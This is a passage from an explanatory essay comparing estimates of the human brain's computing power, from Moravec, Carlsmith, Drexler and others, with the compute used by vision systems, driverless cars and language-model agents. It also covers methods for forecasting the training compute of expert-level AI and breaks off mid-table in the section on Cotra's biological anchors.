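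But this reasoning does not establish the brain's efficiency at chess. Moravec put people's ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, which is an efficiency of less than 10⁻¹⁴ for a brain of 100 million MIPS. If a brain can be that inefficient at arithmetic and close to fully efficient at sight, its efficiency at chess could be 1/30 or 1/30,000.

Carlsmith makes a similar point about multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which takes a great deal of brain activity to do mentally but only one FLOP on a computer. He doubts that the brain activity people use to play noughts and crosses, draughts, chess and Go has any simple relation to the computing power machines have needed to match them. Recognising objects such as predators and food is probably a better test of the brain's capacity.

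A reliable whole-brain estimate would give an amount of computing power that should be enough for expert chess, given the right program. Working out how much less would be enough requires knowing how efficiently an expert's brain plays chess, which no one has measured independently of chess computers.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith's 2020 report is the most thorough attempt to estimate the computing power of the whole brain. He wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts, and he looked for an amount of computing power that would be enough for any cognitive task the brain can perform. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares this to planning a brick bridge by studying an existing one. Counting its bricks may show that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. A steel bridge would have no obvious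 "equivalent" in bricks at all, so he does not claim that any number of FLOP/s is equivalent to a brain.

Joseph Carlsmith calls Moravec's approach the functional method because it starts from the function of a brain region. The other three methods start from the brain's cells, its energy use and its internal communication.

The mechanistic method, to which Carlsmith gives the most weight, estimates the cost of modelling the signals between neurons. A neuron signals by firing electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through its synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith estimates that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second. He allows 1 FLOP for the effect of each, or up to 100 to cover complications and learning, which gives

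10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s to 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Working out when each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, so the total is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This range could be too low if the details inside a neuron matter more than Carlsmith assumes. One network imitates a detailed model of a single neuron, and running a network like it for every neuron in the brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The range could also be far too high, as he shows by applying the method to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that switch up to 10⁹ times a second, so someone who did not understand the chip and allowed one FLOP per switch would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect a lower requirement somewhat stronger.

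The limit method uses the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary computer operations erase bits. Even an ideal computer running on 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit-erasing FLOP/s. Matching the brain might require more than this, because the brain might compute in ways that erase fewer bits.

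The communication method compares how quickly information moves in brains and in computers. The research group AI Impacts estimated the brain's communication capacity and multiplied it by the usual ratio of FLOP/s to communication in eight top supercomputers. The result was 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought the brain's communication was no better than that of a single V100 GPU, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith discussed this method only briefly and did not check these estimates.

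Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, his 10¹⁵ is ten times Moravec's figure. The two estimates rest on different evidence, but the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is so wide that it includes Moravec's figures from both the 1980s and the 1990s.

### Newer models of the retina

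Moravec's program detected edges and movement. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to different light levels, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Because the program leaves out these functions, its operation count may be too low to match the retina.

Neuroscientists have since trained neural networks to predict the signals of ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, and Carlsmith uses two of these networks. One predicts the responses of salamander cells and could do so for 2,500 cells with about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or roughly 10⁷ per cell. The other predicts the responses of primate cells and needs about 10⁵ FLOP per 0.83-millisecond step, or about 10⁸ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith treats as the computation needed for one cell. For the million ganglion cells of a human retina,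 these figures give 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, compared with Moravec's estimate of 10⁹.

Carlsmith scales both kinds of estimate up to the brain in several ways:

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the networks' 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
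| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |

The estimates range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ operations per second. The choice of scaling factor accounts for up to a thousandfold difference, and the choice of retina model for a further 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold difference.

The network estimates are probably too high for a machine that only has to see as well as a person. The salamander network takes 50-by-50-pixel black-and-white images. An efficient image classifier (a network that names the main object in a picture) handles 60 times as many input values, yet uses about half as much computation at ten images a second. The classifier also has to find edges, and then does much more with them. Predicting the exact spikes of each cell may be harder than extracting the same useful information from an image.

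But the networks are also incomplete models of the retina. They were trained on a narrow set of images, they do not adapt to different light levels, and their predictions still contain errors that might matter. Carlsmith therefore considers them only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He is also surprised by the gap between the computing power the networks use and Moravec's figure. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts he consulted, expected Moravec's numbers for edge and motion detection to be accurate. If they are accurate, the retina's other functions would have to account for nearly all of a 10,000-fold or 100,000-fold difference.

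### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina, can be compared with more capable programs. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. On a standard test with 1,000 categories, its five best guesses include the right category about 95 per cent of the time, roughly as often as a person's. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

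To scale this up, Carlsmith has to estimate what share of the brain's capacity goes into similar work. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, and the primary visual cortex, or V1, contains 0.3 to 3 per cent. Only part of their activity resembles image classification. The network also falls short of human vision, so he multiplies its cost by a further factor. In his middle case, classification takes 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which is 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain, and a network that fully matched people would need 100 times the computation:

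10¹⁰ × 100 / 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 10¹⁰ × 100 / 0.0001 = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

| Case | Share of the brain | Extra computation to match people | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle: 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High: 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

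Carlsmith calls the last two inputs "very made-up". The share of the brain may not have a correct value. He compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, where even "at least a millionth" might not be a sensible answer.

There is some evidence that classifiers and the visual cortex do related work. Early layers of these networks detect edges and curves, as neurons in the visual cortex do. Networks trained on object recognition can also account for about half of the predictable variation in the activity of some visual areas in monkeys. But V1 also does other things. In mice, its activity reflects the animal's movements and its estimate of its position in a maze. In one study of monkeys, the image shown explained more than 15 per cent of the variation in firing for only about half of the V1 neurons.

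The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested that the visual cortex might be predicting future inputs and rewards instead of detecting objects. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, he said that computing estimates based on comparing the visual cortex with neural networks were highly uncertain. He was more comfortable with estimates based on counting spikes, and his best guess was 10 to 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse.

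The extra computation needed to match human vision is equally hard to estimate. In one test on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on their usual tests. Like the Go programs that lose to simple tricks, they can fail on inputs that a person handles easily. Carlsmith's factor of 100 comes from a larger network that did better on such photographs, and he chose the factor of 1,000 without specific evidence. The results in the table also depend on the choice of task. A network that locates several objects in an image uses about 300 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, so starting from it would raise all the results.

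Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight than the mechanistic one because it is unclear what the visual cortex does, the retina may differ from the rest of the brain, and no program fully reproduces what either of them does. He still takes the visual cortex figures as weak evidence that matching the brain would not take much more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If it did take substantially more, EfficientNet-B2 would have to be using only about 0.1 per cent of the computation needed to do the work of 1 per cent of V1.

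The mechanistic method doesn't require finding a program that matches a brain region, but it has a similar weakness. Its estimate is reliable only if a model built from simple spikes and synapses would perform as well as a brain, and nobody has built one that does.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

More recent estimates are mostly higher than Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *GATE (2025)*, an economic model of AI automation, multiplies his figure by 10 to 100 to allow for software that is less efficient than the brain. This increase does not come from a new measurement of the brain. The model assumes that the hardest tasks to automate need 10²⁴ FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, give or take a factor of 100.

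*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale (2026)* uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. It attributes the range to differences in which neural events are counted. Adding the processing in a neuron's branches and then slower chemical signals raises the total by orders of magnitude.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain (2025)* gives a still higher estimate of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This range matches 86 billion neurons, each updated 1,000 to 2,000 times a second at 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per update. The update rate is the fastest at which a neuron could fire, whereas Carlsmith estimates that neurons fire once a second or less on average. A program that calculated only when a neuron fired would need about a thousandth of the lower figure or less, if each update took the same number of FLOP.

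The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (2025)* considers a more demanding goal, simulating the brain's cells and their electrical activity over time. It concludes that simulating a human brain would require a large cluster of processors, but no more than a system such as xAI's Colossus can provide. Matching human performance might take far less computing power, because the simulation has to reproduce how the brain works as well as what it can do.

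## Testing brain-based estimates on vision, driving and software work

Any task that machines now do about as well as people is a test of the brain-based figures. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a whole brain and a task occupies a thousandth of it, about 10¹² FLOP/s should be enough for the task. Programs that recognise images and speech can run on far less. The computers in self-driving cars have at least as much capacity as the brain-based figures imply. For software work, the result depends on how much text the system processes and how many attempts it makes.

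### Drexler's comparison

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made this kind of comparison in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He asked whether a computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, had more capacity than a human brain. For each task he chose a program that did it about as well as people, and calculated what fraction of the computer it would use at a human pace. He then estimated what fraction of the brain's activity the same work would take. The ratio

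R = fraction of the brain / fraction of the computer

is above 1 if the computer has more capacity than the brain.

His image example is Inception, a Google network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. At ten images a second, it needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 10⁻⁵ of the computer. The visual cortex makes up more than 10 per cent of the brain, and Drexler supposed that Inception's work would take about 1 per cent of it, or 10⁻³ of the brain. This gives

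R = 10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵ = 100.

The computer would have the capacity of 100 brains, so one brain would be worth 10¹³ FLOP/s. He treated speech recognition (Baidu's Deep Speech 2) and translation (a Google system, at one sentence a second) in the same way:

| Task | FLOP/s at a human pace | Fraction of the computer | Assumed fraction of the brain | R | Implied FLOP/s for one brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
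| Recognising images | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Transcribing speech | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 10¹² |
| Translating text | 10¹¹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 100 | 10¹³ |

The ratio compares published figures for the computer with an estimate for the brain that rests on judgement. Drexler started from the rough size of the relevant brain areas and assumed that the task would take 1 or 10 per cent of an area. He acknowledged that no part of the brain performs the same task as the machine, and that even early visual processing depends on feedback from higher areas.

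He argued that the fraction still has limits. For the early stages of vision, he thought a value above 0.1 or below 0.001 would be hard to defend. To conclude that the computer had less capacity than a brain, one would have to believe that Inception's work takes less than 10⁻⁵ of the brain, or a ten-thousandth of the visual cortex. The argument is good if Inception really does the work attributed to it. Carlsmith's middle case also used 1 per cent of the visual cortex, but his factor of 100 for the shortcomings of classifiers raised the result to at least 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

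The choice of tasks also favours a low estimate. Drexler could only use tasks that machines already did well in the 2010s, and those tasks probably need the least computation. Tasks that machines mastered later, or still do badly, may need more computing power for the same share of the brain.

### Image recognition

In his 1998 article on the brain, Moravec drew on existing programs to list what robot vision could do at different computing speeds. He thought 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space and 10,000 MIPS for finding objects in clutter. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, 10,000 MIPS equals the 10¹⁰ FLOP/s that Inception needed, although Inception's task was different: naming the main object in a photograph. Taking 0.1 per cent of Moravec's whole-brain estimate gives 10¹¹ instructions a second, and the same share of Carlsmith's gives 10¹² FLOP/s.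 Inception therefore needed 10 to 100 times less computing power than the brain-based figures.

Inception came close to a skilled human on the test it was built for. The 2014 version left the right category out of its five guesses for 6.7 per cent of the images. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had practised on the categories, missed 5.1 per cent, and later networks did better than he did. But the test rewards telling apart 120 breeds of dog, and classifiers of that generation did much worse with everyday objects in unusual settings.

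More capable vision networks use much more computation. Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, has a version with 6.7 billion parameters. It turns an image into a description that small additional programs can use to name objects, trace their outlines or estimate their distance. It divides a standard 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 squares and does about two operations per parameter for each, so at ten images a second it needs

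2 × 6.7 × 10⁹ × 196 × 10 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s,

which is 2,600 times as much as Inception. If this work also took 0.1 per cent of the brain, a whole brain would be worth 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If it took the entire visual cortex, or 10 per cent of the brain, the figure would be 2.6 × 10¹⁴. DINOv3 does more than Inception, so it deserves a larger share, but nobody knows how much larger. Drexler's conclusion that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's capacity holds in one case and fails in the other.

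### Driving

Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence* that computers of over 100 MIPS were driving robots across the country. He was probably thinking of Navlab 5, a Carnegie Mellon University van that crossed the United States in 1995. Its computer steered for 98.2 per cent of the 2,849 miles, while the researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. So 100 MIPS was roughly enough to follow a road, but a person still had to steer for about 50 miles and watch for danger throughout.

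Driving without a person has taken far more computing power. In 2019 Tesla began fitting its cars with a computer that could perform up to 144 trillion operations a second, and said that this was all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Tesla would have to replace the computer for customers who had bought the self-driving package. That computer's peak speed was over a million times the speed Moravec associated with following a road, and higher than his figure for the whole brain.

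Newer designs have more computing power. In October 2025 Nvidia announced a standard design for driverless cars with two of its Thor computers, each rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they can do about twice the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain. Drivers can talk while driving, which suggests that driving doesn't use the whole brain. If it uses 10 per cent, Carlsmith's figure implies that driving needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about a twentieth of what the two Thor computers can do.

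These ratings overstate the computation that driving requires. They are peak speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the arithmetic usually counted in FLOP. Manufacturers also install spare capacity for future software and in case a chip fails. And the cars process images from many cameras at once, whereas a driver sees only a small area sharply at any moment.

The best evidence that machines can match human drivers comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It reported that, over 127 million miles up to September 2025, its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had in the same areas. That comparison doesn't show how the cars would fare against skilled drivers, and they drive only in areas Waymo has mapped and can get advice from remote staff. The safety figures don't include the cars' computing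 power, so they can't show how much safe driving requires.

### The running compute of a language model

Vision and driving are closer than office work to what the brain evolved for. Language models also write computer programs, so they can be compared with trained professionals. They process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. As in the chess networks, a model does about two operations per parameter for each token, but many large models use only a small share of their parameters, called active parameters, for any given token.

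GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It has 744 billion of them, of which 40 billion are active for each token. If it writes 50 tokens a second, it needs

2 × 40 × 10⁹ × 50 = 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s,

or 1/250 of 10¹⁵. At the speed of human speech, about 3.3 tokens a second, it would need only 2.7 × 10¹¹. The calculation leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

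Memory is a tighter limit. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5 takes up 744 gigabytes. To write 50 tokens a second for one user, the hardware must read 40 gigabytes of parameters for every token, or 2 terabytes a second. This takes 60 per cent of the memory speed of an H100, a common Nvidia processor, while the arithmetic takes only 0.4 per cent of its peak arithmetic speed. Carlsmith's assumption of adequate memory therefore leaves out most of the hardware cost of a language model serving a single user.

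### How long a task can models complete?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how well language models do software work by comparing them with people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on a set of tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the human time. They defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time, which is the point where its curve crosses 50 per cent.

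A horizon of ten hours therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents (models that use software tools over many steps) are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. The people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average.

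*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

Estimates of long horizons are uncertain. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. One reason is that few long tasks have measured human times. An earlier version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026).

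Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from the November report. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from inside AI companies are also lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

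The writer Ramez Naam considers such data a better guide than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. He notes that METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A specialist working at that speed would finish a 27-hour task in 2.7 hours, which fits OpenAI's 46 per cent fairly well. With the same adjustment, the projections for 80 per cent success would still be three to four times as long as Naam's figures.

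### From a rate to a total

GLM-5's 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s is the rate for one copy writing one answer. It leaves out the time a task takes, the text the model has to read, and any failed or parallel attempts. A system could run 1,000 copies at once and keep the best result without changing the rate per copy. For long tasks, it is better to compare the total computation used.

A brain worth 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 10²⁰ operations in 27 hours. Suppose that a model the size of GLM-5 attempts the same task, writes 1 million tokens, and reads another 9 million of code, documents and test results. Its total is

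2 × 40 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

about 1/120 of the brain's. Writing 1 million tokens takes 5.6 hours at 50 tokens a second. Averaged over that time, the total comes to 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, ten times the rate for writing alone, because most of the computation goes into reading.

A model with a 50 per cent chance of success needs two attempts on average, if the attempts are independent and a test can identify a correct answer. That would raise the total to 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 120 attempts would match the brain's total. The best public models may be much larger than GLM-5, but their developers do not publish the models' sizes. A model with ten times as many active parameters would reach the brain's total in 12 attempts.

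Spending on AI agents gives another rough check on the brain-based estimate. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, that would pay for 800 hours. At the processor's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 800 hours of use would total 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, 100 times what a brain would do in an eight-hour day if it ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The agents' real total is certainly lower, because list prices include other costs and profit, and processors run well below peak speed when they generate text. Even so, one researcher's agents could plausibly use more computation than the estimate implies for the researcher's brain.

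More attempts do not always make up for a lack of skill. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made much faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1 per cent gain in speed. The AI agents had up to $10,000 per run to cover their operation and experiments, but the two best models achieved gains of only about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR estimated that no model was better value than people above a budget of $3,300, and that some were not better value at any budget.

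### What software results say about the brain

The software results are compatible with Carlsmith's view that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough. A model like GLM-5 runs on much less, and so would a single copy of a leading model if it is no more than ten times larger. But his estimate covers everything a brain can do, including controlling a body and learning on the job, and METR's tasks test only a small part of that.

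The models may fail at judgement because they lack the right training, so their failures do not show that the hardware is too slow, any more than a lost chess match does. Newsroom America notes that the method behind recent gains in coding and mathematics is harder to apply where success is difficult to define.

Drexler's method could in principle turn the software results into an estimate for the whole brain, but nobody has measured what share of the brain a programmer uses to read, plan, remember and reason. If the model in the 27-hour example matched the programmer at 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a share of 100 per cent would give a whole-brain estimate of 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and a share of 1 per cent would give 4 × 10¹⁵. Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ are both within that range.

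## Estimating the compute needed to train an expert-level system

The figures for GLM-5 cover only the use of a finished model. Training it is a separate cost, and it can take billions of times as much computation as a single task. A language model needs about six operations per parameter for each token it learns from, three times as many as it needs to process a token in use. By the same rule, one pass through the training data of the chess network that reached a blitz rating of 2895 requires

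6 × 270 million parameters × 80 symbols × 15 billion scored moves ≈ 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The network could choose more than a billion moves with that much computation.

This calculation works only because the network already exists and someone has measured its rating. To estimate the training compute of a system that nobody has built, researchers have extrapolated from smaller versions of the same problem, from the rate at which language models improve at predicting text, and from the size of the brain.

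### Small boards and large ones

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex to test whether the compute needed to learn a small problem predicts the compute needed to learn a larger one.

Jones trained about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, using AlphaZero's method, in which a network learns by playing against itself. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and rated them by their games against one another. The best played as well as MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. Training all the networks took about 500 GPU-hours.

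On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training stayed near random play at first, then rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Jones set perfect play at zero and fitted one rule to the rising part for all seven board sizes:

rating = 510 × log₁₀(training FLOP) − 430 × board size − 4,400.

For a 9-by-9 board, the rating reaches zero at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Each step up in board size lowers the rating by 430 points, and making up that loss takes seven times as much training compute (10^(430/510)). When Jones fitted the rule to only the smaller boards, it predicted the results on the larger ones well, and the error shrank quickly with each board size added to the fit.

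By this rule, training a system to play perfectly would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on an 11-by-11 board and about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a 19-by-19 board. The second figure is much less reliable, because it extends a pattern seen across seven board sizes to a board ten sizes larger than the largest of them, and MoHex cannot check for perfect play on a board that large. Human experts do not play perfectly, so matching them would take less training. If the best human players were 1,000 points below perfect play, it would take about 90 times less, but Jones's ratings include no humans and so do not show the actual gap.

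Jones also measured how far training can replace computation during play. On the 9-by-9 board, a program with ten times as much training could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the compute during play. This trade-off held until the program no longer searched ahead. At that rate, reducing the compute used during play by a factor of 1,000 would take about 350 times as much training. An estimate of training compute should therefore include the amount of computing power the finished system may use.

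With more search, a given network's rating rose along an S-shaped curve, so extending a straight line from the steep part would overestimate the gain from further search. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted part of Jones's data with a curve that allows for such bends, and accurately predicted the ratings at larger search sizes.

### Other games improve at other rates

Neumann and Gros repeated the experiment with Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). In Pentago, players try to line up five pieces and rotate part of the board after each move. Ratings again rose with the logarithm of training compute until the programs approached perfect play. Ten times as much training compute raised ratings by about 220 points in both games, even though Pentago has up to 288 possible moves per turn and Connect Four has at most seven.

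In Hex, the same increase added about 510 points. To close an 800-point gap, a program would need 37 times as much training at the Hex rate and 4,300 times as much at the rate for the other two games. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. It might come from the games or from the design of the networks, since Jones varied the number of layers and Neumann and Gros did not.

They also found that the best network size grows about fourfold for each tenfold increase in training compute. AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero used far smaller networks than this trend implies. If the trend holds for chess and Go, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better after the same amount of training, but they would have been slower during a game.

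*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that these regularities let a developer choose the network size and training budget in advance. The method works well for this if the developer can measure the rate on the problem at hand. It is much harder to apply to expert work outside games, because medicine and law have no small version of the problem comparable to a 3-by-3 board.

### The direct approach

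Language models improve predictably in a different quantity, called the loss. It measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text written by people. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to get from the loss to expert performance, which their organisation, Epoch, calls the direct approach. They used a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had fitted in 2022:

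L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited training, because no one can predict human writing perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes C = 6ND operations. With the best division of C between a larger model and more data, the formula becomes

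L − E ≈ 814 / (C/6)^0.1536.

This excess loss determines how easily a judge can tell the model's text from a person's. An ideal judge would know exactly how likely the model and the person are to write each token. Suppose the judge starts with even odds and reads until one answer is 90 per cent certain, or has odds of 9 to 1. Measured as the natural logarithm of the odds, the evidence for that answer is then 2.2. The answer is wrong a tenth of the time, so the evidence for the right one averages (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.2, or 1.76. Each token adds evidence equal to the excess loss, L − E, on average, so the judge needs an average of 1.76 / (L − E) tokens.

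Human judges miss most of this evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that human judges need a constant multiple of the text an ideal judge needs. This "slowdown" factor is probably between about 10 and 290. They also guessed that a model would be transformative, meaning it would greatly change the economy, if an expert needed between 3,100 and 142,000 tokens to identify it. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are a slowdown of 53 and a text of 21,000 tokens, about the length of a long scientific paper.

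With these values, the calculation runs as follows:

1. If a human judge needs 21,000 tokens, an ideal judge needs 21,000 / 53, or about 400.
2. The excess loss must then be 1.76 / 400, or 0.0044.
3. Solving for the training compute gives C = 6 × (814 / 0.0044)^(1/0.1536), or about 10³⁵ FLOP.

The estimate is extremely sensitive to the two guesses. The exponent 1/0.1536 is about 6.5, so dividing the slowdown by ten multiplies the required compute by about three million. Across the range for the slowdown alone, the estimate varies by a factor of more than three billion. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested measuring the slowdown in experiments with human judges.

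The estimate also depends on the formula's constants. In 2024, Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues refitted the formula to Hoffmann's data and obtained different values, which reduce the estimate by a factor of 400, to about 3 × 10³² FLOP. Barnett's own estimate for transformative AI was already lower than the 2023 calculation, at around 10³² FLOP with 2023 methods, give or take a factor of 1,000. Epoch AI also cautions that its interactive version of the model does not represent its authors' overall views.

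### Does indistinguishable text imply equal competence?

The direct approach assumes that a model is at least as competent as an expert if a judge cannot tell their work apart. In Barnett and Besiroglu's example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a chess model from a human grandmaster. Few games last that long, so the model probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

The assumption is close to a mathematical fact for an ideal judge. A model that lost more games or wrote more faulty programs than the expert would produce different sequences of moves or tokens, and the judge would eventually notice. The assumption is much weaker for a human judge. At an excess loss of 0.0044 per token, a text of 21,000 tokens contains 93 units of evidence, and 2.2 units are enough for 90 per cent certainty. The human judge has taken in less than 2 per cent of this evidence. The rest may be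 harmless quirks of style, but it may also include a wrong step that invalidates a proof.

Whether the text shows the quality of the work also varies by field. Sempere (2023), reviewing the approach, gives the example of a software repository that could have come from an expert programmer or an AI. The test works well here because a judge can run the software. It works less well for a scientific paper, because a model could describe a plausible experiment that never took place. Such a paper would be useless as science, but the text might not reveal this.

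The loss can also be a poor measure of skill. Neumann and Gros compared their networks' predictions with those of a program that had solved the game, and found that the loss did not reliably predict how playing strength would improve. The loss is an average over all positions, so a few bad moves can decide a game but barely change the loss.

Barnett and Besiroglu present their figure as an upper bound, since a model can be competent without resembling a person. AlphaGo, for example, played moves that no professional would have chosen and still won. This is a good reason to expect the real requirement to be lower, but the figure depends on the scaling formula holding over many more orders of magnitude than anyone has tested.

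### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated training compute from the size of the brain. The report, written at Open Philanthropy, concerns a model that could by itself speed up economic growth about tenfold, which is far more than matching an expert at one task. Its main estimate multiplies the computation for each second of work by the length of each training example and the number of examples:

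training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8.

F is the compute per second that the finished model needs to run at a human pace. Cotra used 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times the central estimate for the brain, because AI designs in 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain's.

P is the number of parameters. Most networks do 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input, and Cotra expected a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. These ranges allow 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters, and the report centres on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. The formula for the number of training examples is based on how much data existing networks need, and it gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples for this model.

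H, the horizon length, is how long the model has to work before the training process can tell whether a small change has improved it. It's the most uncertain of the inputs, and Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible:

| Horizon length | Training compute (FLOP) |
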